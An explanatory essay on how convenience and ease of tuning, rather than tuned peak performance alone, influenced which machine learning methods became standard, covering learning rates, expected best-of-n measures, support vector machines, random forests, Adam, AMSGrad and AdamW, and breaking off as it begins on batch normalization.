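# How convenience and tunability decide which machine learning methods become standard

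## What tuning costs and how ease of tuning is measured

Machine learning means building computer programs whose behaviour comes from data instead of hand-written rules. Almost every step has rival methods. For example, *OmniOpt* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than a hundred candidate rules for adjusting a neural network during training, yet most practitioners use the same one or two. The standard method for a job is the one practitioners use unless they have a reason not to, and it appears in published papers, software defaults and training recipes.

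When two methods compete to become standard, the winner could be the one that performs better after careful tuning or the one that is easier to get working. These are often different methods, because nearly every method has settings that somebody must choose before training starts, and choosing them well takes time and computing. Weighing ease against performance requires definitions of both that can be measured from a set of training runs.

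### Weights, loss and the learning rate

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers that it multiplies by are its weights, and a large model has billions of them. The loss is a single number for how wrong the outputs are on a batch of examples. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, so a small move against the gradient lowers the loss. Training repeats such moves many thousands of times. In stochastic gradient descent, the simplest version, each step is:

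new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The computer calculates the gradient. A person chooses the learning rate, which fixes how far each step goes.

*Practical Recommendations for Gradient-Based Training of Deep Architectures* (Bengio, 2012) defines a hyperparameter as a variable that people set before the learning algorithm runs and that the algorithm does not select itself. Deep learning methods can have ten or more hyperparameters. Bengio advised anyone with time to tune only one to tune the learning rate.

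A network with a single weight shows why the learning rate matters. If the loss is 5w², its minimum is at w = 0 and its gradient is 10w, so each step of gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − 10 × the learning rate. At a rate of 0.1, the weight reaches the minimum in one step. At 0.001, each step covers one percent of the remaining distance, and more than a third of the original distance is left after 100 steps. At 0.21, each step multiplies w by −1.1, so the weight overshoots the minimum and ends up further away each time. After 100 steps it is almost 14,000 times as far from the minimum as when it started. The weight diverges at any rate above 0.2, which is 2 divided by the curvature of the loss (here 10).

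In a real network the curvature differs from one direction to another, and the most sharply curved direction limits the learning rate for all of them. Training fails above that limit and is slow well below it, and the best rate tends to be close to it. Bengio put the best rate within about a factor of two of the largest one that does not make the loss diverge. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* that, in models without an extra normalization step in their attention layers, the rate at which training broke down fell as the models grew, so a rate that works on a small model can make training fail on a large one.

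### What a search costs

Researchers usually find good hyperparameters by testing different values. In random search, a researcher sets a range for each hyperparameter, draws combinations at random, trains a model with each, and keeps the one that does best on validation data, which is held out from training. The tuning budget is the number of these trials or the amount of computation they use.

Training a large model takes so much computing that researchers can run very few trials. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), one training run of a model with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens (fragments of words) took about 40,000 hours on an H200 chip. The researchers trained each final configuration at only two or three learning rates, picked in a broader search, and skipped the repeat runs that would have shown the effect of chance. Smaller models need less computing, but a fair comparison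 requires training many of them. For *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), researchers judged that searching every combination of settings would take too much computing, so they tuned models of 124 million and 720 million weights on short runs and kept the settings for longer ones. They still trained 2,900 models and used roughly 30,000 GPU-hours, which is fewer hours than the single run above, although the chips may not be comparable.

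Developers' accounts give a rough upper limit on their spending on tuning. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the training runs that produced released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The share was 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, both Chinese developers. The rest covers synthetic data, basic research, unreleased models and searches over settings, so tuning accounts for an unknown part of it.

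Skipping the search for good settings can reverse a comparison between algorithms. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) used nearly a million GPU-hours on ten algorithms that learn behaviour from recorded data. On 49 datasets, they compared their tuned models with runs that used the settings recommended in the original papers. The algorithm BCQ outperformed IQL with the recommended settings, but IQL was ahead after tuning.

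### Kinds of convenience

"Easy to use" covers at least six properties, and a method can have one of them without the rest.

The most obvious way for a method to be easy to tune is to have few settings. Suppose a run succeeds only if every hyperparameter falls in the best third of its range, independently of the others. A random trial then succeeds one time in 3 with one hyperparameter, one time in 27 with three, and one time in 2,187 with seven. The assumption is crude, but it shows why an extra setting that could improve a method in principle can make it worse within a fixed tuning budget.

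A method that has a learning rate can still be easy to tune if a poor choice of rate does little harm. Wortsman and colleagues measured this harm as learning-rate sensitivity. They trained a model at rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and averaged the gap between the loss at each rate and the loss at the best rate. They capped the loss of diverged runs at the untrained model's loss, so that one failure could not dominate the average. A sensitivity of zero means that every rate in the range works equally well.

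Other methods are very sensitive to their settings, but their defaults carry over from one problem to the next. This is called hyperparameter transfer, which means using settings found on a small model, or for another method, without searching again. One technique for it, μP, adjusts each layer's learning rate to the network's width so that the best overall rate stays the same as the network grows. In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), trying seven learning rates on the full-width network took about 22.3 GPU-hours, while trying them on a network a quarter as wide and checking the result with one full-width run took 5.1. Wortsman and colleagues tested a simple version of μP and found that the best rate stayed the same, but sensitivity to the learning rate did not fall. They noted that this sensitivity hardly matters in practice if the best rate does not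 change.

Some settings directly specify the quantity a researcher wants to control. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a model's internal activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Earlier versions used a penalty to keep the number of active entries low, so a researcher who wanted 50 active entries had to guess a penalty, train the network, count the active entries, and guess again. The TopK design in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher can set k to 50. The researcher still has to choose k, but no longer has to search for a penalty that produces the desired number of active entries.

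Short training runs and simple code also make a method easier to tune. If one method trains in half the time of another, the same computing allows twice as many trials. Complicated code adds work before the first trial begins. For example, Muon, an optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into changes of weights), does extra matrix multiplications at every step, and its reference code repeats them on every chip. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, reported Muon's results on AlgoPerf, a benchmark that times how fast training algorithms reach a target on nine tasks. Dividing the extra work among the chips raised Muon's score from 0.38 to 0.42 with the settings held constant, a smaller gain than the rise from 0.31 to 0.42 that came from better settings with the code held constant.

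### Two senses of superiority

People often defend a less convenient method as more principled. They may mean that it has a theoretical guarantee, such as a proof that training will converge or that the procedure optimizes the intended quantity. Or they may mean that it has a higher tuned peak, which is the performance a method reaches with the best possible hyperparameters.

A theoretical guarantee and a high tuned peak do not imply each other. A proof holds under its assumptions, which the loss of a neural network may violate. A tuned peak is measured on particular tasks, and a finite search can only show that the peak is at least as high as the best trial. Proofs can also support the more convenient method. Prabhu Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, point to a family of optimizers whose designers proved that they are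 robust to the choice of hyperparameters, which is a guarantee of convenience. Li and colleagues' optimizer benchmark scored robustness to hyperparameters separately from convergence, cost, memory, stability and generalization, and no optimizer came first on every criterion.

### Expected best-of-n performance

A useful measure has to account for both how easy an optimizer is to tune and how well it performs at its best. Prabhu Teja S and colleagues illustrated this with hypothetical optimizers. One performs equally badly at every setting, so a measure of ease alone would rank it first. Two others reach the same best performance, but one does so only in a narrow range of settings, and a measure of best performance alone would rank them equally.

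Dodge, Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a measure that handles both cases: the mean of the best result in n random trials. It follows from the distribution of single-trial results. Let V be the score of one trial with randomly drawn hyperparameters. The best of n independent trials is at most v only if every one of them is at most v, and the probability of that is P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. By the same argument the best is strictly below v with probability P(V < v)ⁿ. The difference between the two is the probability that the best equals v exactly, and weighting each possible score by it gives the mean:

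expected best of n = sum over v of v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

Researchers can estimate both probabilities from a search they have run anyway, by counting what share of its trials scored at or below each value, so the measure needs no further training. At n = 1 it equals the average score of the trials, and it rises towards the best observed score as n grows.

In an invented example, each trial of method A scores 90 with probability 0.1 and 70 otherwise. The probability that all n trials score 70 is 0.9ⁿ, so A's expected best score is 90 − 20 × 0.9ⁿ. Each trial of method B scores 86 with probability 0.6 and 80 otherwise, so B's expected best score is 86 − 6 × 0.4ⁿ.

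| Trials (n) | Expected best of A | Expected best of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0 | 83.6 |
| 5 | 78.2 | 85.9 |
| 10 | 83.0 | 86.0 |
| 15 | 85.9 | 86.0 |
| 16 | 86.3 | 86.0 |

B scores higher with up to 15 runs and A with 16 or more, so the better choice depends on the budget. A student with ten runs is better off with B and a company with a hundred is better off with A, even if they agree on all the facts. A paper that reported only the best scores after a long search would show 90 for A and 86 for B, and the student couldn't learn from it how the methods compare at ten runs.

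Between 7 and 15 trials, A usually beats B even though A's mean score is lower. A wins whenever its search has found the 90, which is more likely than not from the seventh trial on. But it then leads by only 4 points, and it trails by 16 when the search misses. On the same budget, someone trying to set a record could reasonably choose A, while someone who needs a dependable result could choose B.

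In real searches, too, the best method can change with the tuning budget. Dodge, Card and colleagues trained two models to judge the sentiment of sentences, running 50 random trials each of logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, and a convolutional neural network. Logistic regression had the higher expected best result up to about ten trials, and the neural network did beyond that. In another experiment, they measured the budget in time and gave one classifier three kinds of word representation. Plain word vectors were the best choice below two hours, a pretrained language model with frozen weights was best between about six hours and a day, and the same model with its weights adjusted to the task was best at ten days.

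The curves are estimates, and they are poor when the search is short. The 2019 formula samples from the observed trials with replacement, so it can count one trial twice, and its estimates are slightly too low on average. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) compared it with an unbiased alternative and still recommended the original, because the alternative's estimates varied more and it picked the wrong model more often. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) introduced confidence bands for such curves. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) showed how wide these bands can be. With 48 trials, bands that assumed nothing about the shape of the curve became uninformative after the eighth, while bands that assumed a simple shape near the optimum extended past all 48. Claims about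 a method's best tuned performance deserve some suspicion when they rest on a few dozen trials.

The result also depends on the ranges from which the trials are drawn. If a researcher doubled A's range by adding only useless settings, its chance of a 90 would fall from 0.1 to 0.05 with no change to the method. Prabhu Teja S and colleagues therefore define an optimizer as an update rule together with a probability distribution over its hyperparameters. Under this definition, a method can become easier to tune as it ages, because a method that thousands of people have used comes with well-known ranges that a new method with an equally good formula lacks.

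### One benchmark, three winners

Kasimbeg and colleagues recently tested the same idea by running 100 random settings for each of four optimizers on AlgoPerf's nine tasks. The optimizers were NAdamW, a variant of the long-standing default, Adam; Muon, mentioned above; AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower average of past gradients to Adam; and single-worker DiLoCo, which wraps an outer optimization loop around an ordinary optimizer. A run's score is the time allowed divided by the time it needed to reach the target, so a run that took half the allowed time scores 2. A run that needed more than twice the allowed time scores zero. For runs that stopped short of the target, the researchers projected the time from the curve so far. A setting failed if its average score over the nine tasks was 0.2 or less.

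| Optimizer | Hyperparameters searched | Settings that failed | Best single setting for all tasks | Best setting for each task | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-worker DiLoCo | 4 | 1% | 0.79 | 1.28 | 61.4% |
| NAdamW | 3 | 70% | 0.99 | 1.51 | 65.5% |
| Muon | 5 | 71% | 0.93 | 1.97 | 47.0% |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 85% | 0.58 | 1.40 | 41.5% |

DiLoCo has the highest expected score with five trials or fewer. NAdamW leads with all 100 trials and one setting for every task, but Muon leads by a wide margin if each task gets its own setting. The number of hyperparameters only partly indicates how easy a method is to tune, since DiLoCo has one more than NAdamW and failed far less often. The share of its peak score that a method keeps when one setting must serve all tasks can also mislead. Muon keeps less than half, but its peak is so high that it still scores almost as well as NAdamW.

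### Tunability as the gain from tuning

In plain usage, tunability means how easily a method reaches good performance within a small tuning budget. Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl (2018), in *Tunability*, gave the word nearly the opposite sense. They start from the expected error of a method on a dataset, and subtract the error at the best settings for that dataset from the error at the default settings:

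tunability = error at the defaults − error at the best settings

They then take the mean or median over datasets. The result measures how much a user stands to gain by tuning, and it was high for support vector machines and low for random forests. A highly "tunable" method in this sense is one that needs tuning. If the defaults of the two invented methods gave their most common results, A would start at 70 and gain 20 points from tuning, while B would start at 86 and gain nothing. A would count as more tunable, although B is far easier to use.

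Prabhu Teja S and colleagues objected that the measure doesn't include absolute performance, so a method that is equally poor at every setting has a tunability of zero, the same as B. It also doesn't include how many trials the gain takes, and it falls whenever somebody publishes better defaults, even if the method stays the same.

Weerts, Mueller and Vanschoren (2020), in *Importance of Tuning Hyperparameters of Machine Learning Algorithms*, use a similar comparison to measure "tuning risk", the performance a user loses by leaving one hyperparameter at its default. Across 59 datasets, they found hyperparameters for which the default did as well as tuning, and in some cases better than a search with few trials. This can happen with Method B, whose default gives 86 while a single random trial averages 83.6, so a user who can do only one run does better to keep the default.

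## 1995 to 2018: from support vector machines to Adam

In the 1990s neural networks lost ground to a method with fewer settings, the support vector machine, which learns to sort examples into two classes. It came from a Bell Labs group whose members included Yann LeCun, Léon Bottou and Yoshua Bengio, all now better known for neural networks. Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, dates the invention to 1991. In 1995 Corinna Cortes, also at Bell Labs, tried an improved version on handwritten digits. According to the online history *Intelligence is not Artificial*, the results were similar to those of the neural network LeCun was developing in a nearby laboratory.

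If accuracy was about equal, something else must have drawn users to support vector machines. Hsu, Chang and Lin, in *A Practical Guide to Support Vector Classification*, mention that people considered them easier to use than neural networks. They also warn that beginners often got poor results because they skipped simple steps, such as rescaling the inputs so that a quantity measured in thousands does not outweigh one measured in fractions.

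### Convex training and a two-way grid

Much of the ease came from the shape of the loss. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. For any two sets of weights u and w, and any fraction s between 0 and 1, this means:

loss((1 − s)w + su) ≤ (1 − s) × loss(w) + s × loss(u)

A convex loss has no bad local optimum, so a training procedure that can no longer improve has found the best solution. Suppose training stops at w, but a better solution u exists. Because the loss is convex, moving a fraction s of the way from w to u gives a loss no higher than the corresponding weighted average of loss(w) and loss(u). That average is below loss(w) for every s above zero, however small, so a small change to w would lower the loss and training could still improve.

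The loss of a neural network is not convex. Swapping two of its internal units, along with all their connections, leaves the output unchanged, so every good solution has an equally good counterpart with different weights. If the loss were convex, the point halfway between the two solutions would have to be at least as good. But at that point the two units are identical, so the network in effect has one fewer unit and may fit the data less well.

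A support vector machine gives each example x a score f(x) and predicts the class from the sign of the score. In the simplest case the score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. With the two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, training minimizes:

½‖w‖² + C × sum over examples of max(0, 1 − y f(x))

The first term favours small weights, which put a wide margin between the boundary and the nearest examples. The second penalizes examples that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side. Both terms are convex, so their sum is too. For a curved boundary, the machine scores a new example by its similarity to the training examples, as measured by a function called a kernel. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ × squared distance). Training remains convex with a kernel.

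Keerthi and Lin point out in *Asymptotic Behaviors of Support Vector Machines with Gaussian Kernel* that this leaves two hyperparameters, the penalty C and γ, which controls the width of the kernel. A low C gives a smooth boundary that tolerates some errors, and a high C pushes the machine to classify every training example correctly. A high γ limits each training example's influence to its immediate neighbourhood, so the machine can memorize the data, while a very low γ makes all examples look alike.

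The user still has to search for good values of the two settings, because choosing them is not a convex problem. But with only two settings, a grid search, which tries every combination from a list of values for each, is practical. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a Python library, a logarithmic grid from 0.001 to 1,000 is usually sufficient. In steps of a factor of ten, that means 7 × 7 = 49 combinations. Hsu and colleagues recommend a grid from 2⁻⁵ to 2¹⁵ for C and from 2⁻¹⁵ to 2³ for γ, and the Java program *Grid Search SVM* follows it. In steps of a factor of four, this grid has 110 combinations.

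The user also learns more from each trial of a support vector machine than from a trial of a neural network. If a support vector machine does badly, the cause is C, γ, the kernel or the data, because the optimization has succeeded. A network might also do badly because of the learning rate, the random starting weights or a run that was too short.

### Random forests and their defaults

Random forests were easy to use in a different way, because they needed little tuning. A decision tree classifies an example by a series of questions, such as whether a patient is over 60. A random forest trains hundreds of trees, each on a random sample of the data and with a random choice of input variables at each question, and combines their votes. It has no learning rate and does not need rescaled inputs, and adding trees takes more time but rarely harms accuracy. People praised the method for working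 with the software's default settings.

Probst and colleagues tested that reputation on 38 datasets, each with two classes to tell apart. They used up to 500,000 runs of each of six algorithms, with random settings, to build statistical models that predict performance at any setting. They then used the models to estimate how much a user gains by tuning. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). They also looked for better defaults and tested them on datasets not used to choose them.

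| Algorithm | Mean AUC gain from tuning, over the package defaults | Mean AUC gain from tuning, over improved defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic net (a linear model) | 0.069 | 0.037 |
| Support vector machine | 0.056 | 0.048 |
| Gradient boosting (trees that correct earlier trees) | 0.043 | 0.017 |
| Single decision tree | 0.038 | 0.016 |
| Nearest neighbours (a vote of similar examples) | 0.031 | 0.006 |
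| Random forest | 0.010 | 0.007 |

Tuning improved the random forest least over its package defaults, which Probst and colleagues call "in line with common knowledge in the web community". Nearest neighbours only needed a better default, and raising the number of neighbours from 7 to 30 left little to gain from tuning. Better defaults hardly helped the support vector machine. Its best γ ranged from 0.003 to 18 across the middle 90 percent of datasets, so no single value could suit them all. Its users had only a few settings to tune, but they had to tune them, whereas random forest users could often skip tuning.

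In a larger experiment, the default settings for random forests were typically safe, but not always. Sipper (2022), in *High Per Parameter*, ran 26 algorithms on 250 datasets and compared 50 tuning trials with 50 runs at the defaults. For most classifiers, the median gain from tuning was close to zero. The random forest classifier's median gain in accuracy was zero, yet it ranked first among the classifiers that benefit from tuning. The ranking gives heavy weight to means and standard deviations, and the forest's mean gain was 154 percent with a standard deviation of about 2,300, which suggests that tuning helped enormously on a few datasets.

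Neither experiment included deep neural networks, the losing side, so the results don't show how much more tuning those networks needed. The popularity of support vector machines also doesn't show whether users valued convenience or theory, because convexity is a mathematical guarantee that also spares users failed runs. Random forests come closer to separating the two, because people used them even though each tree is grown by choosing the best next question, with no guarantee that the finished tree is the best one.

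Neural networks then came back, although training them was still not a convex problem. *Neurons spike back*, by Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, dates the networks' spectacular results in image recognition and translation from 2010 onwards. Kernel machines were also inconvenient by then, because they compare training examples in pairs, and a million examples make about half a trillion pairs. Still, researchers who moved to neural networks accepted more settings and gave up the guarantee of a global optimum in return for much better results. This counts against convenience as a general explanation. Convenience may decide between methods of similar accuracy, as it seems to have done in the 1990s, but a large enough gap in performance can outweigh it.

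### How Adam sets the size of a step

When neural networks came back into wide use, many more people had to choose learning rates. Plain gradient descent uses one rate for every weight, although gradients in different layers can differ greatly in size. Kingma and Ba (2014) noted in *Adam* that people training image networks often picked a smaller rate by hand for the convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns. The method makes this kind of adjustment automatically for each weight.

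Two earlier optimizers had already divided each weight's gradient by a measure of its past size. AdaGrad used the sum of all past squared gradients, so its steps kept shrinking. RMSProp used a moving average, which lets old gradients fade. Adam adds a moving average of the gradient itself and a correction for the start of training. If g is the gradient of one weight at step t, Adam first updates the two averages:

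m = β₁ × previous m + (1 − β₁) × g

v = β₂ × previous v + (1 − β₂) × g²

Both start at zero, so at first they are too small. Adam corrects this bias by dividing each by the total weight that it has given to real gradients so far:

m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ)

v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

Then it moves the weight, with α as the learning rate:

new weight = old weight − α × m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Kingma and Ba recommended α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. At these values m mostly reflects the last ten or so gradients and v the last thousand, while ε only prevents division by zero. The first step shows the effect of the division:

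| | Gradient of 0.001 | Gradient of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| m | 0.0001 | 100 |
| v | 0.000000001 | 1,000 |
| m̂ | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| √v̂ | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Adam's step | 0.00099999 | 0.001 |
| Gradient descent's step at the same rate | 0.000001 | 1 |

In Adam, two gradients that differ by a factor of a million both produce a first step about as long as the learning rate. Later steps are usually shorter. If the gradient alternates between +1 and −1, m, the running average of the gradients, settles near ±0.05, while v, the running average of their squares, stays near 1, so each step is only about 5 percent of the learning rate. Adam therefore takes longer steps when successive gradients agree than when they conflict.

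The bias correction prevents overly large steps early in training. Without it, the first step at the default settings would be 3.2 times the learning rate, and the tenth step with a constant gradient would be 6.5 times, because v approaches its full value much more slowly than m. Kingma and Ba tested a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and regenerate data, without the correction and found that training became unstable when β₂ was close to 1.

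Adam makes the learning rate easier to choose. In gradient descent, multiplying the loss by 100 makes every step 100 times as long, so the user has to divide the learning rate by 100. In Adam the factor cancels out. Kingma and Ba argued that the learning rate roughly caps how far a weight can move in one step, so a user who knows how far the weights need to move can guess the right order of magnitude for the learning rate. They wrote that the hyperparameters "have intuitive interpretations and typically require little tuning".

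Their main experiments did not test that promise. They searched a dense grid of settings for every optimizer and compared the best result of each. After this tuning, Adam's lead was often small. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, it was about as fast as gradient descent with momentum, a version that also averages past gradients, and on a convolutional network it was only slightly better. Adam's clearest advantage was over SFO, a more elaborate method that approximates the curvature of the loss. Each SFO step took five to ten times as long as Adam's, and SFO failed to converge with dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off units during training.

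Adam spread quickly anyway. In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) called Adam and its relatives a default choice for common types of network, although gradient descent with momentum still produced the best results on popular image datasets.

### An error in the proof

Adam also came with a convergence proof, but it was wrong. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019) found the error and constructed a simple problem on which Adam fails. Their paper, *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, was first presented at the ICLR conference in 2018, where it won a best paper award.

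The proof concerns a setting in which a new convex loss arrives at every step. The measure of performance is regret, which is the optimizer's total loss minus that of the best fixed weight in hindsight. Kingma and Ba concluded that Adam's average regret per step shrinks to zero. Their proof relied on the effective learning rate, α / √v, never rising. That holds for AdaGrad, because its sum of squared gradients can only grow. In Adam, v falls as a large gradient fades from the average, so the effective learning rate rises.

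Reddi and colleagues' counterexample has a single weight x, which must stay between −1 and 1. The loss is Cx at every third step, where C is greater than 2, and −x at the other two. The losses over three steps add up to (C − 2)x, so the best choice is x = −1. With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²), Adam goes to x = +1, the worst allowed value.

If C = 3, then β₂ is 0.1. Once the averages have settled into their cycle, √v is about 2.86 at the step where the gradient is 3, so Adam moves the weight down by 3/2.86, or 1.05 times the learning rate. Over the next two steps √v falls to 1.31 and then 1.04, so the two gradients of −1 move the weight up by 0.76 and 0.97 times the learning rate. Each cycle therefore moves the weight up by a net 0.68 times the learning rate, which is the wrong direction. Plain gradient descent would move the weight down by 3 times the learning rate and up by 2 times, and so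 reach the right answer.

Few people would set β₂ to 0.1. With β₂ = 0.999, v barely changes within a cycle, so all three steps have nearly the same divisor and Adam moves the right way by about half a learning rate per cycle. Reddi and colleagues therefore proved more generally that for any fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, Adam fails on some problem. The usual settings satisfy this condition. In one of their demonstrations, with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, the gradient is 1,010 once in 101 steps and −10 otherwise, and Adam again ends at the worst point.

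AMSGrad repairs Adam by changing one line and adds no hyperparameter. It divides by the square root of the largest v so far, so the effective learning rate can never rise. In small experiments on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, AMSGrad matched or beat Adam after a grid search for both. On the simplest task, it was also somewhat less sensitive to its settings.

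Adam remained the standard method. Heilman and Mohanty (2026) observe in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* that Adam still appears to be more widely used than AMSGrad, even though AMSGrad has better guarantees. This is good evidence that a better guarantee alone is not enough to make practitioners switch. It is weaker evidence that convenience decides which method becomes standard, because AMSGrad had the same settings as Adam and was almost as easy to use. Users could have switched easily, but they had little reason to expect a gain.

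AMSGrad's original convergence proof also had an error. In *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, Tran and Le (2019) found that it treated unequal hyperparameters as equal, and they supplied a new proof and a modified algorithm. AMSGrad also has a practical drawback. Suppose a weight's gradients are normally about 1 and a single gradient of 1,000 arrives. With β₂ = 0.999, √v jumps to about 32. In Adam, √v is back near 1 after 10,000 steps, but in AMSGrad that weight's steps stay about 32 times smaller for the rest of training.

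### Why the flaw did little harm

Practitioners kept using Adam after it lost its convergence guarantee in 2018, partly because the guarantee had never covered the neural networks they were training. The original proof applied to convex losses, with a learning rate and a β₁ that decrease over time. Kingma and Ba wrote that it did not extend to neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

A second explanation, from *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), is that Reddi and colleagues fix β₁ and β₂ first and then construct a problem on which Adam fails to converge with those settings, whereas practitioners start with the problem and then choose the settings. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a fixed class of problems, Adam converges if β₂ exceeds a threshold and β₁ < √β₂. It converges to a point where the gradient is zero, or to the neighbourhood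 of such a point if different batches of data have different optima. Adam can diverge in a region below the threshold. They compare this to gradient descent, which nobody considers broken even though it converges only if the learning rate suits the curvature.

The threshold for β₂ rises with the number of batches in the dataset, so it is lower for large batches. Zhang and colleagues checked the pattern by training on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 with 2,500 combinations of β₁ and β₂. The error was small for almost every β₁ when β₂ was large, and about 1.4 times as high when both were small. Adam's recommended β₂ of 0.999 is at the safe end of the range. Based on their convergence theorem, they advise raising β₂ first when a run goes badly, and raising it more when batches are small.

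Heilman and Mohanty have since generalized the counterexamples, proving that no fixed choice of β₁ and β₂ is safe on every problem, either for Adam or for several of its relatives. They use the same three-step cycle with C only slightly above 2. The upper limit on C depends on the settings, and their formulas put it at about 2.00005 for Adam's defaults. The two directions then almost balance, and choosing the wrong one adds less than 0.00004 to the average loss per step. The theorem covers the default settings, but this example gives their users little reason to worry.

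### AdamW and the separation of two settings

A different repair to Adam did catch on. It concerned weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and often helps a network do better on new data. Programmers commonly implemented it as an L2 penalty: they added (λ/2) × the sum of squared weights to the loss, which adds λw to the gradient of each weight w. In plain gradient descent this amounts to the same thing as shrinking the weights directly. In Adam it does not, because the penalty's gradient goes through the same division as everything else. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the resulting update, in simplified form, as:

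new weight = w − α × (m̂ + λw) / (√v̂ + ε)

A weight whose gradients are typically around 10 shrinks by about αλw/10 per step, while one whose gradients are around 0.1 shrinks by about αλw/0.1, a hundred times as fast. This difference was an unintended side effect of the code.

Loshchilov and Hutter's version, AdamW, takes the decay out of the division:

new weight = w − s × (α × m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) + λw)

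Here s is a schedule factor that typically falls from 1 towards 0 during training. All weights now shrink at the same rate, and at any given point in the schedule, λ alone sets that rate.

Separating weight decay from the learning rate makes the two settings easier to tune. Under an L2 penalty in plain gradient descent, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction α × λ, where α is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the penalty. If a certain amount of shrinkage is best, halving α means doubling λ, so on a chart with one setting on each axis, the good combinations lie along a diagonal. Loshchilov and Hutter describe a point on that diagonal where changing either setting alone made the results worse but changing both could improve them, so a user who tunes one setting at a time gets stuck there. With the decay separated, the good region lined up with the axes, and a search over λ alone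 found a good value even at a badly chosen learning rate. If the settings were fully independent, a user with ten candidate values for each could search them in turn with 20 runs instead of 100. In practice some dependence remained, and longer training called for a smaller λ.

AdamW also performed better. On CIFAR-10 and a shrunken version of the ImageNet photograph collection, it cut the test error by 15 percent relative to Adam with an L2 penalty. The penalty had been close to useless in Adam, whose best results were no better with it than without it. When researchers classifying brain signals replaced Adam with AdamW and kept the same settings, one network's accuracy rose from 61.3 to 72.0 percent. Loshchilov and Hutter hoped that practitioners would no longer need to switch between Adam and gradient descent depending on the task, which is an argument from convenience. But since AdamW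 both made the search easier and improved the results, its success does not show which mattered more. Compared with AMSGrad, it offered a gain that users could see in their own test scores.

### Citations, recipes and library code

Zhang and colleagues counted more than 230,000 citations of the Adam paper in December 2025, and Heilman and Mohanty nearly 250,000 in July 2026. Citations show fame as much as use, so published training recipes are better evidence. Heilman and Mohanty quote four, all for well-known language models:

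| Model | Optimizer | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Adam | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| GPT-3 | Adam | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Llama 2 | AdamW | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | AdamW | 0.9 | 0.95 |

Three companies chose the same pair of values for the last three models, and β₁ has stayed at the value Kingma and Ba recommended. Either these values are close to the best for large language models or developers copy them from one another, and we cannot tell which from the recipes alone. Developers train such models with large batches, and the lower β₂ fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that large batches reduce the β₂ threshold for convergence. Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 also share a weight decay of 0.1, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives as the typical value for language models.

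Software made the choice easier still. Volunteers wrote versions of AdamW for PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras and other libraries soon after the paper came out, and the textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes it as the default optimizer in many modern frameworks. But the library code often differs from the published algorithm. Wortsman and colleagues note that the default versions in PyTorch and Optax, a library from Google DeepMind, multiply the decay by the learning rate:

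new weight = w − s × α × (m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) + λw)

This version keeps the first benefit of AdamW, because all weights still shrink at the same rate, but it loses much of the second, because doubling the learning rate also doubles the decay. *Weight Norm Control* (2023) found this coupling in most implementations and noted that it complicates tuning. When Wortsman and colleagues made the decay independent of the learning rate, as Loshchilov and Hutter had recommended, their models became less sensitive to the learning rate. The version of AdamW that many people get by default is therefore harder to tune than the one in the paper, even though it takes only one line of code to use.

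## 2015 to 2026: normalization layers

Normalization layers make training easier by changing the network rather than the optimizer, as AdamW does. Each layer in a deep network works on the output of the one before, so errors in scale compound. If each of 50 layers makes its signal 10 percent too large, the final output is 117 times too large. A normalization layer rescales the signals to a fixed size along the way, so a poor learning rate or poor starting weights do less damage.

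### Batch normalization

The method that made such layers popular came from two Google researchers, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum x of its inputs. Batch normalization takes the mean and variance of x over the examples in the current batch and computes:

output = scale × (x − mean) / √(variance + ε) + shift

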